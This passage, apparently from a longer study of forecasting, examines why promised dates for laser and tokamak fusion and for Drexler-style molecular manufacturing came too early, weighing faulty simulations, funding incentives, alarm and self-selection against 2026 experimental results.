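A promise that a particular machine will reach a stated result by a stated date is much easier to check than a remark that fusion is 20 years away. Since the 1990s, a weapons laboratory, an international consortium and dozens of private companies have made such promises. They worked under different pressures, so their records help a little to distinguish the causes of forecasting dates that are too early.

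### The National Ignition Campaign

The National Ignition Facility (NIF) is a giant laser at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Its beams heat the inside of a small metal can, called a hohlraum, until the walls give off X-rays. The X-rays blast away the ablator, the outer layer of a tiny capsule, and the recoil crushes the deuterium and tritium inside. If the fuel becomes hot and dense enough, helium nuclei from the first fusion reactions heat the rest. This process, called alpha heating, has to become strong before a shot can reach ignition.

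According to Laser Focus World's *Will NIF number nuclear fusion among its accomplishments?*, NIF was projected in 1994 to cost about $1 billion and be ready by 2002. It opened in 2009 and cost $3.5 billion. The National Ignition Campaign, the programme of experiments meant to achieve ignition, had until 30 September 2012, the end of the fiscal year. *Nuclear Weapons*, a report by the US Congress's audit agency, GAO, records that this deadline had already slipped by a year and that the campaign's cost had grown from $1.6 billion to over $2 billion.

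Livermore's leaders were still confident. At the facility's dedication in 2009, the laboratory's head, George Miller, expected ignition "relatively shortly after we turn the facility on". Science News' *Ignition Failed* traces much of this confidence to computer simulations, which had more than a million lines of code and drew on measurements from hundreds of nuclear explosions.

The simulations overestimated the fusion yield. About ten months before the deadline, Steven Koonin, who had started a series of outside reviews, said that the best shots had produced only 20% of the predicted yield, even after scientists had made ad hoc adjustments to the codes. Physics Today's *NIF ignition milestone remains elusive with 10 months to go* also reported the campaign's own measure of progress, the experimental ignition threshold factor. This number combines a shot's fusion yield with a measure of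 how tightly the laser compressed the fuel, and a value of 1 corresponds to a million joules (one megajoule) of energy in fusion neutrons. The best shot had reached 0.1, and the figure was the same when ten outside reviewers met in May 2012.

*External Review of the National Ignition Campaign* (Crandall, 2012) summarised what those reviewers thought had gone wrong. The laser worked very well, but less of its energy reached the capsule than the codes predicted, so the capsule imploded more slowly than the goal of 370 kilometres per second. Above about 300, ablator material mixed into the fuel and the yield collapsed, at a lower speed than the codes had predicted. The implosions also seemed lopsided. Fuel compression had reached 85% of what ignition required, but the pressure at the centre was only a third to a half of the target. To match the measurements, modellers had been altering the assumed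 X-ray drive by as much as 60%, though better data on the ablator had just cut this correction to about 20%.

The campaign ended without ignition. In Physics Today's *NIF to shift emphasis after the facility's failure to achieve ignition*, Deeney, an official at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which funds NIF, said the schedule had assumed that the codes were a good guide. He said he would have been announcing ignition if they had been accurate.

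### What reviewers and critics had expected

Outsiders had given better short-range forecasts. In 2005 the NNSA asked JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, to assess the plan for ignition by 2010. JASON thought the necessary technologies would probably be ready in time. However, according to *Study Cautiously Optimistic on Inertial Confinement Fusion*, it called success in the first attempts "possible" but "unlikely". The independent experts whom GAO consulted in 2010 agreed about the first attempt. GAO also complained that Livermore's new outside committee would report to the laboratory's director instead of the NNSA, and would mostly review work after the laboratory had done it.

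The ten reviewers in 2012 correctly considered ignition by the end of that year "highly unlikely". But several were optimistic about ignition within a few years, and it took ten years. Most of the reviewers worked on laser fusion or closely related physics at other institutions. Working outside the project may have helped them judge its next six months, when the results were already poor, but it did not make their forecasts for the following decade reliable.

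The harshest critics doubted that NIF would ever succeed. Stephen Bodner, who had led a laser fusion programme at the Naval Research Laboratory that favoured a different method, predicted in 1995 that the implosions would not be symmetrical enough. In a report on the website of the NRDC, an environmental group, a critic examined Livermore's images from the first experiments. The critic found that capsules in shots the laboratory considered symmetrical looked blotchy, as if they were breaking apart.

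By 2016 even the NNSA doubted whether NIF could reach ignition. An agency report quoted by the American Institute of Physics said the question was whether NIF could do so "in its current configuration and not when it will occur". Bodner told Physics Today, in *NIF may never ignite, DOE admits*, that the field had taken 21 years and many billions of dollars to vindicate him.

On 5 December 2022, NIF delivered 2.05 megajoules of laser light to a target and got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy. The team had replaced the plastic capsules of 2012 with diamond ones and changed the shape of the laser pulse, but the laser was essentially the same. In April 2025, a shot released 8.6 megajoules from 2.08 megajoules of laser light. Neither result came close to producing net electricity, because the laser draws about 300 megajoules from the grid for each shot. The fusion energy was about 1% of that in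 2022 and 3% in 2025.

Livermore therefore missed its date by a little over ten years. By the campaign's looser standard it missed by about nine, because a shot in August 2021 released roughly 1.35 megajoules, about 1.1 of them carried by neutrons. Measured from the 2009 dedication, the laboratory had allowed itself just over three years and took thirteen and a half, about four times as long. The students in Buehler and colleagues' thesis study took only about 1.6 times as long as they had predicted.

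Bodner was right that symmetry was a serious problem, and his scepticism was a better guide to the outcome in 2012 than Miller's confidence. But he was wrong to treat the problem as insurmountable. The NNSA's 2016 statement has held up better than his because it expressed only doubt, and only about the current configuration. An investor who concluded from the missed deadline that laser ignition was impossible would have been as wrong as Livermore, in the opposite direction.

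Faulty simulations explain this failure better than salesmanship does. Livermore had reason to sound hopeful in public because Congress was paying for the facility. But it also used the simulations to set the schedule and design the experiments, and managers who privately distrusted them would have had good reason to plan more tests of the basic physics. The reviewers criticised the campaign for continuing to adjust its shots by trial and error without resolving the discrepancy between the simulations and the experimental results. Self-selection could also have contributed if people who trusted the simulations were more likely to join or stay, but the reviews give no evidence about that.

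There is also some dispute about who set the deadline. Physics Today's *NIF quest hobbled from the start* (2016) described it as self-imposed and absurdly ambitious, though the scientists its writer had met at Livermore did not feel they had set it. A review panel under Alvin Trivelpiece, a former director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, argued that deadlines for this kind of discovery are often unrealistic. Physics Today's *Ignition effort may be slowed as Livermore facility misses milestone* reports that the panel wanted the work to continue even if the campaign failed, which was good advice. But Livermore had itself given much bolder dates. Its scientists hoped that a power plant based on NIF's approach could supply commercial electricity in the 2020s. Nuclear News (2013) was still describing the plan for a demonstration reactor after the campaign had failed.

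### ITER's schedules

ITER, the international tokamak in southern France, should eventually produce ten times as much fusion power as its operators use to heat the plasma, but it will not generate electricity. China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States signed the agreement to build it in 2006, and the project has since replaced its schedule three times.

| Year announced | Start of operation | Years away | Approximate construction cost |
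|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2016 | 10 | €5 billion |
| 2010 | 2019 | 9 | €15 billion |
| 2016 | 2025 | 9 | €20 billion |
| 2024 | 2034 | 10 | €25 billion |

ITER's planned starting date slipped by 18 years over 18 years, so it was no closer at the end of that period than at the beginning, even though the machine's design was largely settled before construction began. The date for experiments with deuterium and tritium, which matter more for fusion power, moved from 2027 in the 2010 schedule to 2039 in the latest one.

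The last row slightly overstates ITER's delay. Under the 2016 schedule, operation would have begun with a brief, low-energy test of an incomplete machine. The 2024 schedule drops that test and starts with a more complete tokamak that can do useful research, so part of the nine-year slip reflects a change in what counts as the start of operation.

The cost figures are less precise than the dates. Members supply most of their share as finished components and do not publish what each one cost, so no exact total exists. The estimates also use prices from different years. Feore (2026), in *Brussels bets on fusion power*, reports that European auditors put Europe's contribution alone at €25.8 billion in October 2025, up €4.2 billion. That is more than the table's figure for the whole project, and the auditors doubted whether the EU could finance its commitments.

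Recent work has gone better. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reported in July that engineers had installed the sixth of the nine sections of the tokamak's core almost six months early, with the last due in about a year. In October, according to World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026), European manufacturers finished their last section of the steel chamber that will hold the plasma. Two years is too short to show that the 2034 date will hold, but so far the schedule is not slipping as earlier ones did.

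Some of ITER's largest recent delays came from manufacturing. In 2022 ITER disclosed cracks in cooling pipes and badly shaped joints on sections of the chamber, and the repairs took years. Dividing the components among seven members made such problems harder to manage. Overconfidence in plasma physics had little to do with ITER's delays, since the machine has not yet made a plasma. American officials could blame the failure of their 1976 plan on missing money, but ITER's delays are hard to blame on that because its members ended up paying much more than they had agreed to.

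No founder or shareholder stood to gain from ITER's early dates, but its managers needed a schedule that seven governments would accept. If they had proposed in 2006 to begin operating in 2034, the governments might have rejected the plan. The managers therefore had an incentive to set early dates, but the ordinary planning fallacy would produce the same dates, and the schedules alone are not enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

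### Dates from private companies

Private companies have given dates that are easier to check, because many fall within a few years of the announcement. Three of the best-known firms are Helion Energy, in Washington State; Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), a spinout of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology; and General Fusion, in Canada.

| Company and goal | Date announced earlier | Position in late 2026 |
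|---|---|---|
| Helion: net electricity from its Polaris prototype | As soon as 2024 | Missed; the company has since reworded the goal |
| Helion: electricity for Microsoft from its Orion plant | 2028 | "Initial operations" in 2028; full power in 2029 or 2030 at the earliest |
| CFS: SPARC, a tokamak built to show net fusion energy | 2025 | Missed; in final assembly |
| CFS: ARC, a first power plant | Early 2030s | Unchanged |
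| General Fusion: plasma at 100 million degrees | 2025 | Missed; about 12 million degrees in October 2026 |

Every date in the table that has already passed was too early, though some projects missed by more than others. SPARC is one or two years late, and CFS has built most of the machine. Shankland (2026), in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*, wrote in August that it would start operating "in coming months", although gentler tests will come before the attempt at net energy. General Fusion's plasma would have to become about eight times hotter to meet its 2025 target. MindLounge's *Why there's a fusion 'breakthrough' every year, but still no power plant* (2026) notes that the company still announced the temperature it had reached as a world first.

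In 2023 Helion agreed to supply Microsoft with electricity from a fusion plant, Orion, that it expected to have running by 2028. Almost every other company was then aiming for the 2030s at the earliest. *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) reports that Helion has since removed from its website the prediction that Orion would begin producing electricity by 2028. Jackie Siebens, Helion's public affairs director, told a conference that "in no universe" would the plant reach its full 50 megawatts that year. She said the contract required Orion to be connected to the grid and to begin operations by the end of 2028. It is unclear whether the contract requires Orion to supply any electricity by then, and neither company would comment.

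Helion also changed its goal for Polaris from "net electricity" to "demonstrating electricity from fusion". Net electricity means producing more electricity than the machine consumes. The new goal is far easier because it only requires converting some of the fusion energy into electricity. Helion said the fusion industry had not defined "net electricity" well. A change like this can turn a missed forecast into a successful one, so anyone scoring a company's forecasts should save the original wording.

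Some plasma physicists doubt the design itself. Timothée Nicolas calculated that a reactor like Polaris probably would not release enough fusion energy to overcome its losses, and told Neuhauser that Helion's assumptions seemed "wrong by orders of magnitude", but admitted to being pessimistic about fusion companies in general. Karl Lackner questioned whether the fuel's nuclei could stay much hotter than its electrons in a working plant, as Helion needs them to. Helion replies that it can recover electrical energy far more efficiently than in older estimates, and before the nuclei cool. Both critics are fusion specialists, so not everyone in Helion's field shares its optimism about the machine.

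CFS has a more conventional design and a stronger argument. Its chief science officer, Brandon Sorbom, recalled that plasma physicists who reviewed SPARC expected it to reach net energy if the company could make the magnets, and CFS has now tested 13 of the main ones. The company designed SPARC to release more than ten times the energy that heats the plasma, so it could fall well short of that target and still reach net energy. Livermore's scientists had also trusted their models, but tokamak models rest on decades of experiments with similar machines. But Shankland works for CFS, and SPARC has not yet tested these predictions.

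### What companies say about themselves and each other

The Fusion Industry Association, the trade body for fusion companies, has surveyed the industry every year since 2021. Most firms in the first survey expected fusion electricity on the grid in the 2030s (Banks, 2021, *Fusion industry predicts electricity generation by the 2030s*). In 2024, 70% of respondents expected it by the end of 2035 and 89% by the end of the 2030s (ANS, *FIA publishes snapshot in time fusion industry report*). In 2025, the figures were 53% and 84% (NEI Magazine, *Fusion funding hits record high*).

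In the 2026 survey, 71% of respondents expected a first plant to deliver commercial electricity by the 2030s. Physics World's *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn* (2026) presented this as growing confidence, because the figure in 2021 was just over two-thirds, but it looks like a fall from the two previous years. The trend is uncertain because the word "commercial" may have made the 2026 question stricter and the mix of firms changes from year to year. But the industry's confidence has certainly not grown as fast as its funding.

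For *The global fusion industry in 2025* (2025), the Fusion Industry Association asked firms when they would deliver power to the grid and when the first fusion plant anywhere would do so. A firm that expects to supply the grid by 2035 should also expect at least one plant to do so by then. But 31 of the 41 firms that answered the first question (76%) said they would do it by 2035, while only 24 of the 45 that answered the second (53%) thought any plant in the world would.

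The association attributes such differences to different firms answering different questions, which is barely possible. Fifty-three firms took part, so eight skipped the question about a plant anywhere. For every firm to be consistent, the 31 that expected to deliver power by 2035 would have to include at least seven of those eight and almost all of the 24 that said yes to that question. More likely, some firms gave their official target when asked about themselves and a more candid opinion when asked about the industry.

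That would be good evidence of an incentive, but the planning fallacy would produce the same pattern. An anonymous survey of the companies' engineers could help distinguish the two explanations, because engineers who were only repeating an official target could then give a later date.

Many of the companies' dates, as the government's were, are in effect conditional on funding, though the companies seldom announce them that way. The firms surveyed in 2025 estimated that together they would need another $77 billion to bring every design to market, about eight times what the whole industry had raised. nuclear-news' *Nuclear fusion's moment of truth* (2026) reports that fusion start-ups raised a record $3.8 billion in the first eight months of 2026, while some scientists considered their timelines far too optimistic.

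### Incentive and belief

Neuhauser judged that Helion's bold claims had helped it raise $1.5 billion. *Helion funding round grows to $500M* (Stiffler, 2026) reports that the company added to its latest round in September 2026, despite the doubts about 2028. But investors seem to reward evidence of progress as well as early dates. CFS has raised more than Helion, $4 billion or about 30% of all the capital in the industry, while promising a power plant several years later. *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (World Nuclear News, 2026) quotes the company as attributing investors' confidence to the visible assembly of SPARC, and its earlier round of $1.8 billion followed a successful magnet test.

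Helion's behaviour is compatible with sincere belief in its deadline. It signed a contract with a large customer and is building Orion before Polaris has produced net electricity, which would be an expensive way to keep up a pretence. But a company can also build early to persuade investors that it is making progress, and the contract requires only a connection and some form of operation by 2028, which is less than the headlines implied. The softer wording on Helion's website shows that its public position changed in 2026, but not what its engineers believed in 2023.

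Here too, firms that predict early dates get more publicity, so the typical firm among more than 50 may be more cautious than the few that journalists quote most. Optimistic people may also be more likely to found fusion companies, but the available surveys cover only people who have already founded one, so they cannot measure this effect.

The Fusion Industry Association (2024) put scientific proof of concept in the mid-2020s, a date that has already arrived, and operating pilot plants in the early 2030s. By August 2026, according to Shankland, NIF was still the only machine to have released more fusion energy than it took to drive the reaction. The European Commission, which is not selling shares to investors, was more cautious in the strategy it published on 2 December 2026. Feore reports that the Commission wants laws, finance and industry ready by 2034 for companies to build Europe's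 first commercial fusion plants, but it set no date for those plants to produce electricity.

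## Molecular manufacturing

Since the 1980s, advocates of molecular manufacturing have predicted dates for the first machine that builds products molecule by molecule. Most of those dates have passed, and nobody has built such a machine. During their first two decades, the advocates had almost no experiments to learn from, whereas fusion researchers could test their expectations on real machines.

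### Drexler's proposal

The idea of molecular manufacturing comes mainly from K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer. His 1981 paper in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences started from the fact that living cells build specific molecules. A ribosome, for example, joins amino acids into a protein in the order set by a strand of RNA. Drexler proposed that chemists design new proteins, use them as parts for simple molecular machines, and then use those machines to make better ones from stronger materials. Nobody could yet predict how a natural protein would fold, but he argued that design would be easier because a designer can choose sequences that fold predictably.

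*Engines of Creation*, Drexler's 1986 book for general readers, introduced the assembler, a tiny machine that would add a few atoms at a time to an object until it was complete. Assemblers could also build more assemblers. His technical book *Nanosystems* (1992), based on his doctoral thesis, describes a desktop factory instead. In this nanofactory, conveyors carry molecules to mechanical devices that press them together at chosen points, and larger devices join the results into bigger parts.

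*Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, a 2015 overview by the American charity evaluator GiveWell, reports Drexler's calculations that each device would carry out more than a million operations a second and that the factory would finish a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds, or just less than three hours. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, so a single device placing a million atoms a second would need 1.6 trillion years to place them all. Finishing in 10,000 seconds would take about 5 × 10¹⁵ devices, which people could make only with the help of other nanomachines. Drexler estimated that a metre-sized nanofactory could make the parts for another one in about 1,000 seconds.

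There are two main routes to a nanofactory. The "soft" route, which Drexler proposed in 1981 and still prefers as a starting point, uses proteins or DNA that assemble themselves in water. He described to GiveWell a sort of 3D printer made of such molecules, accurate to about a nanometre, which engineers would gradually replace with stiffer and drier machinery. The "hard" route begins with scanning probe microscopes, which can move single atoms. It relies on mechanosynthesis, pressing a reactive molecule against a chosen spot so that a chemical bond forms there. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who lead a loose group of researchers called the Nanofactory Collaboration, wanted to go straight to building diamond this way.

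Drexler's calculations describe what a finished nanofactory could do, but they help little in predicting when anyone will finish one. *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World*, an advocate's article in MIT Technology Review, compared the theory of nanomachines to the theory of computation. Engineers understood the electrical relay in the 1820s but built no computers from relays until much later, because they lacked the theory. The comparison is a fair argument for doing theory early, but it is also an example of a delay of about a century.

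### Five dates from 1995

In 1995 Wired magazine asked five specialists when the first molecular assembler would appear.

| Specialist | Position at the time | Date for an assembler | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richard Smalley | Chemist, Rice University | 2000 | 5 |
| Robert Birge | Chemist, Syracuse University | 2005 | 10 |
| J. Storrs Hall | Computer scientist, Rutgers University | 2010 | 15 |
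| K. Eric Drexler | Institute for Molecular Manufacturing | 2015 | 20 |
| Donald Brenner | Materials scientist, North Carolina State University | 2025 | 30 |
| Mean | | 2011 | 16 |

All five dates were too early. Smalley, who gave the earliest, won a Nobel Prize the following year for the discovery of fullerenes and later became the best-known critic of assemblers. Drexler, who had staked his career on the idea, gave the second-latest date. If early dates came from devotion to the technology, Drexler's should have been earlier than Smalley's.

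Self-selection could still have affected the poll. In a letter printed in Baum's *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (2003), Smalley recalled reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 and called it "the trigger event that started my own journey in nanotechnology". The book had therefore drawn him into the field before the 1995 poll. Others had ties to the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded to prepare society for the technology. Birge had sat with Drexler on the committee for its 1993 prize, and Foresight lists Hall among the people who wrote to Scientific American about a sceptical article on nanotechnology. The field was small, and Wired could not have used a forecast from anyone in it who thought assemblers impossible, because "never" cannot be averaged with dates.

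The five also may not have meant the same thing by "assembler". Drexler meant a machine that could build complicated products, including copies of itself. A chemist in 1995 might have applied the word to any instrument that puts atoms where its user wants them. By that definition, Smalley's forecast of 2000 was not bold, because an IBM team had already spelled out the company's logo in xenon atoms in 1989. According to Time's *The Engines of Creation*, that demonstration took nanotechnology from devotees of Drexler's book into research laboratories. By 2001 Smalley was arguing in print that assemblers could not work. Either he had changed his mind within six years or his forecast was for a less capable machine, and the poll doesn't show which. The mean of 2011 may therefore average dates for different inventions.

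Drexler's forecast date was steadier than those for fusion. *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast*, an essay by a sympathiser, says that in 1986 he predicted assemblers within 30 years, which implies 2016. Nine years later he gave Wired a date of 2015. Only after that did the date start to move later. In interviews in 2014 and 2015, Drexler and Chris Phoenix, another advocate, told GiveWell that a form of molecular manufacturing powerful enough to change society might be possible within a decade, given substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed. The three other scientists GiveWell interviewed thought it was further off.

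### How alarm selects for early dates

Phoenix and Mike Treder started the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology in December 2002. They expected nanofactories to bring great benefits but also arms races, mass surveillance and cheap weapons, and they wanted governments to prepare. *A Time to Prepare* (Treder, 2005) repeated the Center's original dates, and *CRN at Five Years Old* (Treder, 2008) revised them.

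| Likelihood | Original date | Date in 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| "Might" become a reality | 2010 | 2010 to 2015 |
| "Likely" (in 2008, "more plausibly") | 2015 | 2015 to 2020 |
| "Almost certainly" | 2020 | 2020 to 2025 |

In its first five years the Center moved its dates later by up to five years, so at the late end of each range the technology was as far away as when the Center began. All the revised dates have now passed. The error in the last row is the most serious. Suppose "almost certainly" meant a 95% chance by 2020, and a more doubtful forecaster had given 50%. The technology did not arrive by then. The Center had given that outcome a 5% chance and the other forecaster 50%, so someone who originally trusted them equally should now favour the doubtful one by ten to one.

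The Center was less sure in August 2003, when Phoenix wrote, according to The Kurzweil Library's *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003), that there was "very little doubt" that the technology would come within three decades, and that it might take only ten years. The three-decade forecast runs until 2033, so it has not yet failed.

Treder explained in 2008 why the dates mattered. Unless the Center could show that nanofactories were coming soon, people might treat its other positions as merely academic. This is a clear case of alarm selecting for early dates, since someone who expected nanofactories in 2100 would have had little reason to set up the Center in 2002. Once the Center existed, its founders could move the date by five years, but moving it by fifty would have removed their reason for urging immediate action. They need not have been insincere. (Eliezer Yudkowsky, now known for his warnings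 about AI, made a similarly early nanotechnology forecast in 1999.)

Alarm can also affect how people interpret news. In Foresight Institute's *Running out of time*, Phoenix reported after a conference in Miami that nanotechnology had advanced much further in a year or two than he had expected. His examples were a method of printing tiny patterns and advances in drug design. Both were real, but neither involved a machine that positions molecules to build products, so they were weak evidence about when such a machine would arrive.

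By Treder's account, mainstream scientists had moved from "never" to "perhaps around 2030 or so", while the Center's dates had slipped only slightly. He cited no survey, but some people outside Drexler's circle did give fairly near dates. Mihail Roco, a chief architect of the US government's nanotechnology programme, said in 2006 that advanced applications such as nanorobotic systems would probably take 10 to 30 years. Foresight Institute's *IEEE Fellows make nanotechnology timing predictions* reports a survey of senior electrical engineers. About 56% thought it likely that manufacturers would be able to make nanostructured materials commercially to exact specifications without machining, and about three-quarters of the dates given for this were within 20 years. That is a much easier goal than an assembler, so agreement on it is weak evidence about the Center's dates.

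### The argument between Drexler and Smalley

Smalley set out his objections in Scientific American in 2001. He argued that an assembler would need many "fingers" to control a chemical reaction, because it would have to hold every atom near the reaction site. He said that fingers made of atoms would be too fat to fit, and that the atoms they held would stick to them.

Drexler replied in a 2003 open letter that he had never proposed such fingers. An assembler would position whole reactive molecules, as an enzyme does, and the atoms within each molecule would stay bonded to their neighbours. Smalley accepted that enzymes do precise chemistry, but pointed out that they work in water and cannot make silicon, steel or most other modern industrial materials. He argued that an assembler using enzymes could build little that biology could not, and that one working without water would need a kind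 of chemistry nobody had.

Drexler answered that machinery could replace the liquid. Conveyors, rather than random motion, would bring molecules together, and keeping molecules away from the wrong partners would prevent most side reactions. He expected millions of reactions a second, as reliable as switching in a computer. Smalley replied that pressing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but usually the wrong one, because the right one requires many atoms to move along a particular path. He thought the list of reactions that would work reliably was bound to be "a very, very short list". He ended by accusing Drexler and the people around him of frightening children.

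Beneath the rhetoric, the two men disagreed about how often a molecule reacts as intended when someone presses it against a chosen spot in a vacuum. A laboratory could answer that question, but neither man had the data. None of the people GiveWell interviewed twelve years later suggested that the exchange had settled whether the technology was feasible.

Drexler also reminded Smalley of Smalley's own remark that scientists who call something possible are "probably underestimating how long it will take", and that those who call it impossible are probably wrong. Smalley had by then made both kinds of claim, first in his forecast of 2000 and then in his later denial.

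Smalley had been a leading campaigner for a national nanotechnology programme, and he believed that talk of dangerous self-copying machines threatened public support for it. The Foresight Institute, which was on the other side of the dispute, presents his attack as a response to that threat. The incentive was real, though, and it was the opposite of the one in fusion. Predicting an early date helped fusion officials win money from Congress, whereas predicting early assemblers could frighten the people who funded ordinary nanotechnology, so leaders in that field had some reason to predict that assemblers would never be built.

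### The 2006 review and the missing programme

Congress ordered a review of the government's nanotechnology programme that was to include whether molecular manufacturing is feasible. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), the resulting report, covered the subject in about four pages. The review comes close to the ideal way to compare specialists' views with those of scientists in adjacent fields.

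The committee identified no specific error in Drexler's calculations, but it did not accept them as forecasts. It said that the attainable error rates, speeds and efficiencies of the systems he described "cannot be reliably predicted at this time", because nobody had demonstrated many of the basic steps. It placed his work outside both ordinary science and ordinary engineering, and compared it with Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 study of space rockets. Tsiolkovsky was right about rockets, but the first satellite did not reach orbit until 1957. The committee had studied the case for molecular manufacturing and was much less certain than the Center. It recommended funding experiments but gave no date, so its report cannot be used to measure how many years too early the specialists were.

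Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering had been harsher in 2004. Their report said that most scientists thought mechanical self-copying robots impossible. GiveWell notes that the report discussed the subject on only two pages, drew on very few sources, and seemed to address the roaming assemblers of 1986 rather than the factories of *Nanosystems*. David Berube, a University of South Carolina professor with a reputation for toughness, attended a hearing for the American review. The Foresight Institute quotes him as saying that the advocates presented "a very strong case" for a place in the national programme.

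Molecular manufacturing received little dedicated support. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2015), Congress appropriated about $20.9 billion for nanotechnology between 2001 and 2015, an average of $1.4 billion a year. The Nanofactory Collaboration values its participants' contributions of time and equipment at about $0.2 million a year from 2001 to 2007 and $0.8 million a year from 2008 to 2010. These contributions total $3.8 million over ten years, and their yearly average is less than a three-thousandth of the federal average. The Collaboration was only one group, but GiveWell found in 2015 that nobody was running a focused programme to develop the technology.

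It is a slight exaggeration to say that molecular manufacturing was "never funded". A British research council supported experiments by Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, from 2008 to 2013, with funding that the Collaboration puts at $3 million. In 2007 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency asked for proposals to build nanowires and similar structures with microscope tips. *Integrated nanosystems for directed assembly of diverse atomically precise building blocks* (Drexler, 2015) presented the soft route to a Department of Energy workshop in August 2015. But none of this amounted to the coordinated engineering project that Drexler had said was necessary.

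Lack of money is a better excuse for some forecasters' dates than for others'. In 1976, American fusion planners attached a budget to each of their dates, and the Nanofactory Collaboration similarly says that its timeline assumes $1 million to $5 million a year. The essay *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast* suggests that the 1986 forecast rested on an unstated assumption that some government could still run a project like the one that built the atomic bomb. Lack of money does not excuse the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's dates, because Treder wrote in 2005 that the technology appeared to be inevitable, and the Center maintained that nobody could prevent it.

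Richard Jones, a British physicist, doubts that politics was the main obstacle. In *The slow road to digital matter* (Soft Machines), he points out that scientists outside the United States were not bound by American arguments, and that proving a Nobel laureate wrong is good for a career. He asks why China has not achieved molecular manufacturing if it is easy. He thinks that the early advocates underestimated the practical difficulties and drew the wrong lesson from biology. A cell's machines work in warm water, where molecules constantly jostle and inertia hardly matters. These machines exploit those conditions, so their existence is not good evidence that stiff, dry, factory-like machines will work at the same scale.

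### What exists in 2026

The laboratory question behind the 2003 argument now has a partial answer. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues attached pairs of carbon atoms to chosen spots on a silicon surface (*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, 2026). They work at CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company, with funding from the Canadian government and the Canadian Bank Note Company.

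Their microscope inverts the usual arrangement, in which a sharp tip hangs above a flat sample. Tall molecules stand on the sample and act as the tips, and the workpiece is a flat silicon chip above them. Hydrogen covers the chip and makes it unreactive. The team first removes two hydrogen atoms at the target, then strips an iodine cap from one of the standing molecules to expose a reactive pair of carbon atoms. With the voltage off, they bring the two surfaces together, moving 50 trillionths of a metre closer on each attempt, until a bond forms. When they pull back, the molecule breaks and leaves its carbon pair on the chip. All this happens in a vacuum at 4 degrees above absolute zero.

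The first pair attached as intended in 184 of 197 attempts (93%), and a second pair attached beside it in 71 of 73 (97%). The team then lengthened each pair into a four-carbon chain, which worked in 45 of 49 attempts (92%) for the first chain and 27 of 32 (84%) for the second. They also drew an X from nine pairs (18 carbon atoms).

Smalley had predicted that this kind of pushing would usually produce the wrong reaction. He was wrong about these four steps, which involved no water or enzymes. His warning that the chemistry is delicate has held up better. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) used the same molecule on bare silicon, where it left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts and often pulled a silicon atom out of the surface instead. They solved this by choosing different reactants, as Drexler had proposed in 2003. They replaced a single germanium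 atom in the molecule with carbon and shortened the molecule's legs, and the new version removed silicon in all 163 attempts.

The experiments also show why calculation alone could not have settled whether the carbon would stay on the chip. That depends on which of two bonds breaks first. Cowie and colleagues' calculations on simplified molecules put the two within about 1% of each other, and slightly favoured the break that would have left the carbon on the tool. In practice the other bond usually broke and the carbon stayed on the chip, as a simulation of the whole process had indicated.

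These results are still a very long way from a nanofactory. If the four steps succeed independently at the measured rates, the whole sequence, which places eight atoms, works about 70% of the time. Without error correction, a part requiring 1,000 such steps would be completed in half of all attempts only if each step succeeded 99.93% of the time. Even Blue and colleagues' perfect score is statistically compatible with a failure rate of nearly 2%. They have begun to correct errors by picking up stray silicon atoms. But no machine in this work builds another machine, the list of reactions is still short, and the carbon sits on silicon, whereas Freitas and Merkle planned to build with diamond.

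The soft route has produced more useful things. Ned Seeman founded the field in which researchers now fold DNA into three-dimensional shapes that they specify on a computer. Chemists have made molecular motors, for which Ben Feringa shared a Nobel Prize in 2016. Researchers have also achieved the first step of Drexler's 1981 plan, which was to design proteins. David Baker's laboratory designed a protein with a fold unknown in nature in 2003, and Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for protein design. But designers now work mostly on medicines and enzymes, and nobody has used proteins or DNA to make a general-purpose assembler. Jones notes that the closest thing in medicine to Drexler's nanorobots may be the self-assembled particles, without gears or motors, that carry messenger RNA in covid vaccines.

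### How far self-selection explains the record

The evidence for self-selection is better here than in fusion, because so many people entered the field through one book, *Engines of Creation*. In *Nanotechnology* (1995), an online notebook last revised in July 2026, a former believer describes reading it in about 1990, when it "clicked", and losing faith by 2004. Whole Earth Review (1990) already complained of a "Cult of Nanotechnology". The group stayed small. The Nanofactory Collaboration had 25 participants in 2010, not all of whom were aiming for a nanofactory, and GiveWell understood that Drexler alone had done a substantial fraction of the work. When people in such a group gave similar dates, they were partly repeating one person's judgment.

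But self-selection does not explain why the 1995 dates ranged from 2000 to 2025, or why Smalley's was the earliest. It also makes the bias hard to measure in years, because many of the scientists who stayed out would have said "never", which cannot be averaged with a date like 2015. A reader correcting for self-selection in this field would have done better to lower the probability that assemblers would arrive by a given year than to add a fixed number of years to Drexler's date.

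The lack of experiments probably mattered more. In the earlier formula, the weight on evidence was close to zero, so people largely kept the beliefs they had arrived with. The Nanofactory Collaboration says that the first known attempt to describe a complete experimental path to a working nanofactory appeared in 2025. The Wired poll's respondents and the Center gave all their dates before anyone had published such a path, so they had no list of steps to time and could not learn from a failed experiment that they were behind schedule.

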